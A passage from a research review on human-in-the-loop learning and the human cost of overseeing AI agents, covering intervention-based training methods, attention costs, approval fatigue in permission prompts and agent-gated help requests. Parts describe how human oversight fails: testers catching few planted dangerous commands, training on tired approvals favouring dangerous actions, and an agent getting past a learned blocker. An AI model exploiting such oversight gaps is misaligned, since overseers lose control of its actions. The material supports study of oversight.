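where a′ is the action the person expects from the robot, E is the average over those expectations, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal curve, so Φ(0) is 0.5.

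The harder it is for a person to intervene, the less a robot can learn from their silence. Suppose the person's action is worth 2, and the robot's expected action is worth either 1.8 or 0.5, with even odds. If c, the effort of intervening, is 1, the person stays silent 79% of the time when the robot's action is worth 1.8 and 31% of the time when it is worth 0.5. Silence then raises the probability that the action is worth 1.8 from 50% to 72%. If c is 3, the person stays silent 99.7% and 93% of the time, respectively, and silence raises the probability only to 52%.

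MILE trains one neural network, the policy, to act and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. At each step, it predicts whether the person will intervene and adjusts both networks if the prediction is wrong or too uncertain. When the person intervenes, it also trains the policy to copy their action. If nobody ever intervenes, training on the predictions still changes the policy, so MILE doesn't have silent-human equivalence.

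On a real robot arm, MILE reached 80% success putting an octagonal block through a matching hole after four rounds of training, with three attempts per round. The starting policy couldn't do the task, and the imitation methods in the comparison barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network and better than always predicting no intervention. In simulation, it matched or beat five other methods on each of four tasks, but the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. The simulation results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would work with people who behave differently.

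### Silence as the absence of a penalty

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) doesn't treat silence as approval. The supervisor can intervene only with an emergency stop, and a step that triggers it gets a reward of −1, much as in RLIF.

An experiment in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, shows why avoiding interventions is often a poor goal. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent, trained to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. An agent that interpreted silence as approval would have had the same problem, because the supervisor didn't intervene when the craft hovered.

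Their alternative, RIFT, starts from a partly trained policy π₀ and penalises departures from it. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω·KL(π‖π₀),

where φ is the probability of a stop, KL measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from π₀, and ω sets the weight of that penalty. RIFT learned to land, because π₀ already contained some knowledge of the task. It can't help if π₀ lacks that knowledge. When the researchers started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, its success rate stayed near 50%.

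If nobody ever presses stop, φ is zero and the best policy is π₀ itself, so in theory an unused stop button leaves the robot unchanged. The researchers tested this by training Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with no intervention penalty, and its performance collapsed. They suspect that their software's formula for action probabilities favoured extreme actions over the ones π₀ normally chose. Replacing the formula with a bell curve centred on π₀'s usual action kept the robot close to its starting performance. Before this fix, training changed the robot even though nobody intervened, and a test with good human feedback might not have revealed the problem.

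### What silence can hide

A person may stay silent after an error because they weren't looking. If a teacher corrects 80% of errors and 5% of correct actions while watching, but looks away half the time, the overall rates fall to 40% and 2.5%. Silence then raises the probability that an action was correct from 50% to only 62%, but an agent that assumes the teacher is always watching calculates 83%.

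Inattention does less harm when silence means only that there is no penalty. In Pronovost and colleagues' tests, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time when the supervisor missed none of the steps that called for a stop, and 95% of the time when it missed 99% of them. Missed stops shrink the average penalty but don't turn it into a reward. RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 20%, with large differences between runs. These supervisors were programs that missed steps independently at random. A person who checks their phone misses many steps in a row, and any error that happens only during that time goes unpenalised.

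Slow reactions cause a different problem, because there is always a moment of silence after an error. In Mountain Car, the agent may take three more actions after a mistake before its trainer responds. A program that immediately counts each silent step as approval would record all four actions as approved. Delays also hurt learners that don't count silence as approval. With a delay of 32 steps, RLIF's success rate in Lunar Lander fell from 62% to 1%, though RIFT's stayed at 99%.

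People may also stay silent because they can't tell whether a move is good, in which case their silence is not a judgement. This happens most often where the agent most needs help. A "not sure" answer, like the one in FRESH, distinguishes these cases from approval.

Other people see the error but hold back from intervening. MILE's effort term partly accounts for this, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current moment, while people may wait to see whether the robot fails in a way they can still fix. Such waiting is consistent with Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people tend to react to several seconds of stalled progress.

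Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people stop giving rewards once an agent seems to have learned its task. An agent that has identified its teacher as reward-focused will take that silence as disapproval and may abandon the behaviour the teacher was happy with.

### A signal for "I am watching"

One way to separate a silent teacher from an absent one is a key that the person holds down while watching. Let w be 1 while the key is down and 0 otherwise. After each silent step, the agent updates the log-odds that its action was correct by

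log-odds ← log-odds + w·ln(0.95/0.2).

If nobody ever presses the key, every update is zero and the run matches the baseline, provided the program meets the conditions for a silent run set out earlier. If someone holds the key and says nothing, the agent changes, as it should. Holding the key uses the channel, so this doesn't break silent-human equivalence. The program should keep w out of the agent's observations, or the agent could learn to behave well only when the key is down.

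Releasing the key stops further updates but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the run matches the baseline only if nobody has ever watched the agent.

The signal reduces inattention errors but doesn't remove them, because people can hold the key while thinking about something else. If they do so 30% of the time, an action met with silence while the key is down is 69% likely to be correct, but the agent assumes 83%. To allow for slow reactions, the program can count a silent step only if the key stays down, with no correction, until the person has had time to respond. People who are unsure need a separate "not sure" button. The key doesn't help when people are reluctant to respond, and it doesn't show whether they mainly praise or correct. When a teacher mainly praises, silence still suggests that the action was wrong, even if the teacher is paying attention.

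None of the experiments described here includes such a signal, so they don't show whether people would use it reliably. A designer could measure this by planting harmless errors while the key is down. If the teacher corrects 12 out of 20, the best estimate of the correction rate is 60%, not 80%, and an action the teacher leaves uncorrected is about 70% likely to be correct. With only 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, so the agent should give silence less weight until the designer has tested the teacher on more errors.

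## What does human attention cost?

A supervisor who holds down a key to show that they are watching can't do much else. Papers on human-in-the-loop learning usually report a narrower measure, the intervention rate, or the share of steps the person controls. Luo and colleagues calculate it for each episode, average it over 20 episodes, and treat a fall towards zero as a sign that the robot works on its own. The rate leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot handle the other steps.

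It also hides how often control changes hands. At a rate of 20%, a 50-minute session contains ten minutes of human control, which could be one long takeover or 300 takeovers of two seconds each. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, point out that each intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work, adds a delay when control switches, and takes time to carry out. Adding the time spent watching gives four separate costs:

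- W, the time spent watching while the agent is in control
- N, the number of takeovers
- H, the time the person spends in control
- R, the time needed to regain context after a switch, such as working out what the robot is doing or finding one's place in other work

The total cost is their weighted sum,

C = aW + bN + cH + dR.

If W, H and R are in minutes, then a, c and d set how much a minute of each counts, and b is the number of minutes added for each takeover. The right weights depend on the job. Watching is most of a safety driver's work, while an operator with ten robots may care more about the number of interruptions.

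The averaging method affects the reported intervention rate. *ReF-HIL* also reports the mean of the per-episode rates. If a person controls 50 of the 100 steps in one episode and none of the 300 steps in the next, that mean is 25%, although the person controlled only 12.5% of all steps.

### Fifty minutes at the wheel

Li and colleagues give enough detail to estimate most of these demands on human attention for HACO, their driving agent. Training took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, so the car made about ten decisions a second. An hour of recorded human driving contained about 36,000 steps, the same rate. The person controlled the car for 8,316 steps, or about 14 minutes, and spent the other 36 minutes watching with their hands on the steering wheel.

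The paper doesn't give the number of takeovers. If each lasted five seconds on average, there were about 166, or one every 18 seconds. The table also assumes that every minute counts equally (a = c = d = 1), that each takeover adds three seconds of effort (b = 0.05), and that a person called away from other work needs 30 seconds to regain context. Only the first row describes the actual experiment.

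| Arrangement | W | N | H | R | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches throughout, short takeovers | 36 | 166 | 14 | 0 | 58 |
| Watches throughout, never takes over | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Called from other work, short takeovers | 0 | 166 | 14 | 83 | 105 |
| Called from other work, one-minute takeovers | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 22 |

The idle supervisor in the second row costs 86% as much as the busy one. In the third row, regaining context would take longer than the whole training session, so the person might as well stay and watch. The arrangement in the last row costs the least, but it needs a reliable way to call the person in time. The agent may also learn less from it, since HACO did much worse when its supervisors took over rarely and drove for longer.

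The choice of measure also changes how methods compare. In the same experiments, HG-DAgger started from 30,000 steps of human driving and then collected another 20,000 under human supervision. At ten steps a second, this took about 83 minutes of a person's time, including at least 50 minutes in control. HG-DAgger required at least 3.6 times as much human time as HACO if only control time counts, but about 1.7 times as much if all the person's time counts.

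Even 50 minutes understates the human time required. Li and colleagues had each participant rest for at least three hours after a session, so one person could complete only two sessions in an eight-hour day. They ran the standard reinforcement learners five times each and HACO three times, but tested the other human-supervised methods only once because human time was limited.

### An unused channel can take up a whole day

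Suppose a robot trains for eight hours and its supervisor never touches the controls. N, H, R and the intervention rate are all zero, even though the supervisor spent eight hours watching. If the program has silent-human equivalence, the robot has learned exactly what it would have learned alone.

A human overseer can't leave early, because nobody knows in advance whether the agent will make a serious mistake later that day. Someone with two seconds to prevent a collision must already be watching when it begins, whether collisions threaten every minute or once a week. The intervention rate therefore doesn't measure how much time a person must spend watching, which depends on how quickly they must react. Saunders and colleagues include this time in their labour estimate by counting every frame the overseer looks at, including harmless ones.

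HIL-SERL required continuous human supervision, but not continuous intervention. Luo and colleagues found that interventions became rarer as training went on, though the operator had to be ready to step in even when the rate was close to zero. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore overstates the need for intervention when it justifies its competing method, which replaces the supervisor's interventions with automatic ones, by saying that HIL-SERL needs continuous human intervention throughout training.

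When a program stops for approval, its user doesn't have to watch it constantly but does have to be available to respond. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a user with these settings can't start a large task and walk away. If they leave for an hour just before a prompt appears, the agent does nothing until they return.

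### What ten minutes of teaching can buy

*GUIDE*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence on live teaching. The study had 50 adult participants with no training in the algorithm or the tasks. Each participant watched an agent learn and moved a mouse pointer over a window to show how well the agent was doing. At every step, the program converted the pointer's position into a number and added it to the environment's reward. It also shifted the feedback by one or two seconds, depending on the task, to allow for human reaction time.

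In GUIDE, a person gave an agent feedback for ten minutes. A neural network that had learned to predict that feedback then replaced them for another ten minutes of training. The agents played a bowling game, searched a maze for treasure, and chased an opponent in hide-and-seek. In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement learner without human feedback. In bowling, all the methods performed similarly.

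GUIDE reached the unassisted learner's level in half the training time. In a 20-minute run, ten minutes of a person's full attention therefore saved at most ten minutes of computer time. That isn't worthwhile in a simulator that can run overnight, but it could be on a real robot. GUIDE's higher success rate is a better reason to use a human teacher, but the experiment ended after 20 minutes and doesn't show whether the unassisted learner would have caught up.

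Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward function, hand-coded by experts, that rewarded the agent for exploring and then for approaching its target. They treated its results as an upper limit for human feedback. The 15 participants who scored highest on short tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning came closer to that limit than the group as a whole, so the value of ten minutes' attention depends partly on who gives it.

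GUIDE's interface makes it harder to define silence. In the maze tasks, the environment gives a reward of −1 at each step to encourage speed. If a person leaves the pointer at +0.5 and walks away, and the program keeps reading it, the agent receives −0.5 per step instead. An unattended pointer leaves the reward unchanged only if it rests at zero or the program detects that nobody is using it.

The type of help also affects how much useful information a teacher can give. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to teach a Mountain Car agent. Ten rated its last action as right or wrong, and the other ten suggested its next one. All the students had half a second to respond at each step and could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired of helping.

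The students who suggested actions gave advice on almost twice as large a share of the steps as those who rated actions, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. That works out to nearly four times as much correct advice per step. Delay probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the best direction usually stays the same for several steps, so a late "go right" is often still correct, while a late rating may apply to a different action from the one the student meant to rate.

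The difference in accuracy is very clear, but the difference in how often people gave advice is less certain, with a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues called this significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another comparison in their paper. It wouldn't be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Each student also taught the agent for only one episode, so the study can't show how people behave after hours of teaching.

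### When a program plays the person

GUIDE's sample was unusually large. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier studies of real-time teaching had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. They add that some studies used a trained agent in place of a person. Abel and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues, and Pronovost and colleagues also used programs instead of people in the experiments described earlier.

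These substitutes make it easy to repeat an experiment and vary one condition at a time. A study that uses them can count takeovers and control steps exactly, but it can't measure W or R, because a program watches without effort and doesn't need to regain context. It also leaves out boredom, fatigue and the decision to stop helping, unless the researchers build them in.

A simulation can make a method appear to need less human attention than it would with real people. Suppose one method needs 20 takeovers during an hour of constant watching, and another needs 30 calls to a person who is otherwise free. The first method needs fewer interventions, but it takes a full hour of the person's time. If each call takes one minute, including the time to regain context, the second takes half an hour. Bignold and colleagues suggest using data from real teachers to make simulated teachers more realistic.

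### Why watching gets harder

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Automation that works well creates a related problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. In its summary of her argument, operators lose more skill and awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to take over when it matters most.

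Something similar could happen within a single training session. Early on, a robot might make a mistake every minute, which keeps its supervisor alert and practised. By the end, it might make one an hour, and the supervisor would have nothing to do in between. Researchers hope for this fall in the intervention rate, but it also makes the remaining mistakes easy to miss.

Missed mistakes can weaken a safety guarantee. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the discounted total of failures during HACO's training:

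[ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the maximum rate at which the supervisor's own actions are unsafe, κ is the maximum rate at which they let an unsafe action through, and K′ measures the range of actions they allow. If the supervisor's own actions are always safe, ε is zero and the limit becomes κ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100κ. If κ rose from 0.001 to 0.003 as the supervisor tired, the limit would triple from 0.1 to 0.3. For the guarantee to cover the whole session, κ has to hold even when the supervisor is most tired.

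Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts. These measures have drawbacks. If two supervisors alternate every half hour and can't do other work in between, each hour of watching takes two hours of staff time.

The strongest claim in this position paper is that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills oversight needs. That goes beyond what has been measured directly in people who oversee agents, and much of the paper's evidence comes from older forms of automation, other uses of AI and self-reports. The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, which is harder to follow.

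### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

*Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Early in a session, people caught about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%.

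This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so the fall measures fatigue alone only if the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to support a new default setting in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

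Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than the results from the planted commands, for which the researchers knew the right answer. Most ordinary commands are probably harmless, and if only 3% deserved rejection, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may examine a plan more carefully than one of many small requests, but they can also reject a safe plan because they want something else. Either way, a high approval rate for single commands doesn't mean users accept whatever the agent proposes.

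### Approving less and interrupting more

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely than newer users to let the agent run without any manual approval, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

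Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely. For example, if experienced users' turns last two minutes and new users' turns last one, experienced users interrupt 4.5 times per 100 minutes of agent work and new users interrupt five times. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

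Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, they most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others already had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Claude, the system under study, assigned these reasons, so they depend on its judgement.

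On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. Each question takes some of the person's attention, which a count of human interruptions doesn't include.

Human involvement also appears to be lower on harder tasks. In data from developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures may miss some human involvement, because Anthropic can't see all of these developers' systems and a person may check the work later.

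Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that users needed to step in less, but it doesn't show how long they spent watching. Anthropic has also reported that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but this doesn't separate watching from other work. All this evidence comes from one company's products, mostly from programmers, and the usage study predates the change in default settings in August 2026.

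### Approving an action doesn't train the agent

When a Claude Code user approves a command, the command runs, but the approval doesn't by itself change the model. In TAMER, a trainer's key press immediately updates the agent's estimates. These usage figures therefore show how people supervise a trained agent and are only indirect evidence about teaching one that is still learning.

The two activities would become more closely linked if a developer later used approvals as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which tired people approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training makes such plans more common, and oversight gets worse. They don't claim to have measured such a loop.

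A calculation shows why it could happen. Suppose an agent receives +1 for each approval and −1 for each rejection, and people approve 98% of safe commands. A safe command then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands, as they did early in Anthropic's sessions, a dangerous command earns an average of 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. If they catch only 5%, it earns 0.90.

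When the reviewers are tired, the advantage of the safe command falls from 0.30 to 0.06. If the dangerous command earned a bonus of 0.1 for finishing the task sooner, training on the tired reviewers' approvals would favour it. With alert reviewers, the safe command would still earn more. Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals should shape training only if developers check them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing, and planted errors could provide one.

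## Who should decide when help comes?

In the human-gated systems described earlier, the person has to keep watching to know when to step in. In an agent-gated system, the agent or a program attached to it decides when to request help, so the person can do other work until a request arrives. This works only if the system can detect when it needs help. If it misses a case, the agent is left with a problem it can't handle, while unnecessary requests interrupt the person's other work.

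Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, compared the two arrangements in a study with ten people. Each person supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. With the agent-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, the human-gated method, they gave up the game and watched all three robots. These are the averages for sessions of 350 time steps:

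| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's. It interrupted people about twice as often as they chose to intervene with HG-DAgger, and its robots completed fewer tasks. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least, and its robots completed 80% more tasks than those of the next best method. Letting the robot decide when to ask for help can therefore work worse or much better than having a person watch constantly, depending on what triggers a request.

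### When is a request worth making?

An agent should ask for help when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the request. Let q be the agent's chance of success alone, h its chance with help, v the value of a success, ℓ the value of what the agent learns for later attempts, and c the cost of the request. The agent should ask if

v(h − q) + ℓ > c.

Suppose a success is worth ten minutes of a person's time, help raises the chance of success from q to 95%, and each request takes three minutes, including the time to regain context. A robot that has finished training learns nothing from a correction, so it should ask for help when 10(0.95 − q) > 3, or when q is below 0.65. During training, a correction might also raise the success rate by one percentage point on each of the next 20 attempts, a total benefit worth two minutes. The robot should then ask whenever q is below 0.85.

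The robot has to estimate q and may get it wrong. If q is really 0.5, help during training brings a net gain of 4.5 + 2 − 3 = 3.5 minutes. A robot that estimates q at 0.9 expects a gain of only 2.5 minutes before subtracting the 3 minutes for help, so it doesn't ask and misses the 3.5-minute net gain. Because a learning agent rarely knows q or ℓ, researchers have tried several triggers in place of this calculation.

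### Spending a fixed amount of advice

If a teacher can give only a limited number of suggestions, the cost of each one is the chance to use it later. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this case with a trained agent as the teacher. The teacher watches a student agent and decides when to advise it, using one of four rules:

- Early advising spends the whole budget on the first states the student visits.
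- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters. The teacher measures importance as I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), using its own Q-values, and advises if I(s) reaches a threshold.
- Mistake correcting requires the student to announce its action first. The teacher advises only if the state is important and it would have chosen differently.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement, using a classifier that predicts the student's action.

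In cell 33 of the lava grid, the best action is worth 0.9 and the worst −200, so the importance is 200.9. In a cell far from the lava, it would be less than 1. But a student that already avoids the lava doesn't need advice in cell 33, so importance advising would waste some of the advice budget there.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising. For one type of student, giving all the advice in the first 1,000 states did not significantly improve on no advice, but reserving it for important mistakes did. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting in some comparisons, although its classifier was right only about 80% of the time. In Mountain Car, the classifier was right 44% to 59% of the time, and predictive advising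 did no better than early advising in three of four comparisons.

These results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best. A human teacher would also have to watch every step to apply the rules. The scheme does have silent-human equivalence, since the student treats advice as a lucky exploratory move and otherwise learns as usual.

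A student can also make a small advice budget last longer by reusing advice. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, note that in a noisy environment, trying an advised action once may not be enough to learn its value. Their students chose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing old advice, and significantly outperformed students that couldn't reuse advice.

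### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

ThriftyDAgger, which learns by imitation, asks for help in two kinds of state. A state is novel if several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the human data, disagree about what to do. A state is risky if the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. The program estimates

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a),

where Q_G is the discounted probability of reaching the goal. Risk matters because a robot may have seen a difficult step many times, such as lowering the ring over the cylinder, and still fail at it. With both triggers, the trained robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 tests, against 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either trigger cut this to 49.

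The user chooses how often the robot may request help, such as on 1% of steps. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Setting thresholds this way controls the number of interruptions but doesn't account for their value. The riskiest 1% of states exceed the threshold however well the robot performs, so a nearly perfect robot requests help as often as one that fails almost everywhere.

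Few requests can still mean a lot of work. In each successful training episode, ThriftyDAgger made 0.88 requests on average and the person controlled 43.6 steps. With HG-DAgger, there were 1.49 takeovers but only 20.3 steps of human control. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers last longer because it returns control only once the robot's risk has fallen below its usual level. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

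B = C(L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the number of human actions in each, and L is the number of steps lost when control switches. The burden is therefore 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger is cheaper only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps.

This formula leaves out the time the supervisor spends watching the robot act, which was about 97 steps per episode with HG-DAgger. If watching a step counts as much as controlling one, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the supervisor, however little each switch adds.

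### Ten people and a hundred robots

When many robots share a few supervisors, someone who helps one robot is unavailable to the others. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Its preferred rule puts robots that have failed and need a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of failing. Early in training, the rule ignores failed robots because supervisors are more useful showing the others what to do.

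They judge a rule by its return on human effort,

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + human time),

where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and human time is in hundreds of steps. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, averaged over three runs. The supervisors were trained programs that could switch between robots instantly. With four real robot arms and two people, the rule was still ahead, but only by a small margin. One reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robot's policy look uncertain even where it doesn't need help.

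A fleet that completes few tasks can also score higher on this measure than one that completes many. With 100 robots and ten people, a fleet that completes ten tasks and never asks for help scores 0.1 × 10/1 = 1. A fleet that completes 2,000 tasks with 30,000 steps of human help scores 0.1 × 2,000/301, or about 0.66. Designers therefore need to report the number of completed tasks alongside the ratio.

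A fleet can depend on people even if they rarely intervene. In Fleet-DAgger, a failed robot stays idle until someone resets it, so if nobody comes, the fleet gradually stops. The robots still running don't improve either, because they learn only from human data.

### Asking when progress stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls, and an agent can use the same signal to decide when to ask for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) call their version of this approach SPARQ. The agent asks if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must wait between requests, and it stops asking when its budget runs out.

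They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm picking up a cube, with a program as the teacher:

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of feedback budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |

SPARQ used about half as much feedback as constant querying, but so did random querying. The experiment therefore shows that constant feedback was unnecessary in this task, but it does not show that a stall is a good time to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was too simple for the timing to matter. They leave a study with multiple seeds to future work.

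### Learning when to ask

A system can also learn from people's opinions of its requests. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a separate gating agent that estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of not asking, and asks when asking is worth more. After each request, the person says whether help was needed and whether their own driving was better than in the previous takeover. The gating agent learns from both answers, so the person can judge a request afterwards instead of spotting the danger in time.

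Real people trained driving agents with this method in a simulator, where the researchers added random control delays and speed changes to make driving harder. The person was involved in 39.5% of the 20,000 training steps, while PVP and RLIF need a person watching at every step. When driving alone on new roads, agents trained with this method succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 17% for PVP and 19% for RLIF, averaged over three runs. Participants also reported less stress.

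The triggers look worse in the comparison with other agent-gated methods. A method that asked for help when its policy was uncertain needed the person for 86.5% of steps, and its trained agent never succeeded. But PVP had reached 86% success in its own paper, so these results may reflect the difficult driving conditions as much as the methods. The new agent's average safety cost per test drive was also higher than RLIF's (5.8 compared with 3.9).

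### Replacing the person most of the time

If a program can recognise when a robot needs help, it may also be able to provide that help. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues add such a program to HIL-SERL, the robot system that learns from both human takeovers and a task reward. The program estimates the robot's progress, V, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. It then measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected gain, ε, per step:

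R = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ[ε − ΔVᵢ],

where ΔVᵢ is the change in progress i steps ago and the weights γᵢ shrink for older steps. If R is high enough, the program looks up a similar failure in its memory, finds a good state that the robot later reached, and steers the robot towards a state like it. The factor 1 − V makes the same stall count seven times as much at a progress of 0.3 as at 0.9, so a robot stuck just short of the goal gets help later.

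Across five real tasks, the program reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a relative drop of 57% measured over three training runs. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, a relative gain of 8.6%. Each success rate comes from 100 test episodes, 20 per task, so the standard error of the seven-point difference is about five points. The drop in human control is much larger than the gain in success, although the program's memory comes partly from earlier human interventions.

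*UniIntervene++* goes further by learning when to use two kinds of automatic help while the robot trains. One steers the robot back to a demonstrated path. The other, CodePolicy, follows a task plan made of simple movements. A scheduler estimates the value of each kind of help and of leaving the robot alone, with a penalty for using help. At intervals, it withholds help to test how well the robot performs alone. In one task, as the robot's success rate rose from 0% to 88%, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

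Across five tasks, people controlled just 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. Automatic help controlled another 55%, so the robot still had help more than half the time. CodePolicy, a program built for the task, supplied much of what a supervisor would have, and the robot's success rate was zero on both tasks where the researchers removed it. On the longest task, people controlled the robot for roughly 24 seconds of a 131-minute run, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone watched the rest.

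The average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. Each figure comes from three evaluation runs of 20 episodes per task. The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each system, and repeated tests of one trained robot don't show how much the result would vary if they trained it again.

Three tasks have the same names in both papers, but the share of steps under human control differs:

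| Task | HIL-SERL, earlier paper | HIL-SERL, later paper | UniIntervene, earlier paper | UniIntervene, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a tube | 30.2% | 39.7% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Fold a towel | 49.8% | 76.6% | 24.1% | 32.3% |

HIL-SERL's rate for the whiteboard doubled between the earlier paper and the later one, while UniIntervene's stayed exactly the same, so the later paper may have reused some of the earlier measurements. In HIL-SERL, an operator decides when to take over, so its rate depends on that person's habits as well as on the robot. The relative savings could differ considerably with another operator.

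### Consulting people rarely and at random

With all these triggers, an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way round this problem in *human in the counterfactual loop*. The system learns to predict the judgement a person would give if consulted, and acts on its prediction. For each decision, there is only a small probability that it consults the person.

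Because the system picks these decisions at random, they are a fair sample of everything it does, including cases where it would not have asked for advice. The person's answers show how accurate its predictions are and provide new training data. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this as ordinary supervised learning that continues during operation. Random consultation would keep showing people new behaviour as the agent changed. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the blocker had stopped learning, and the agent found a way past it.

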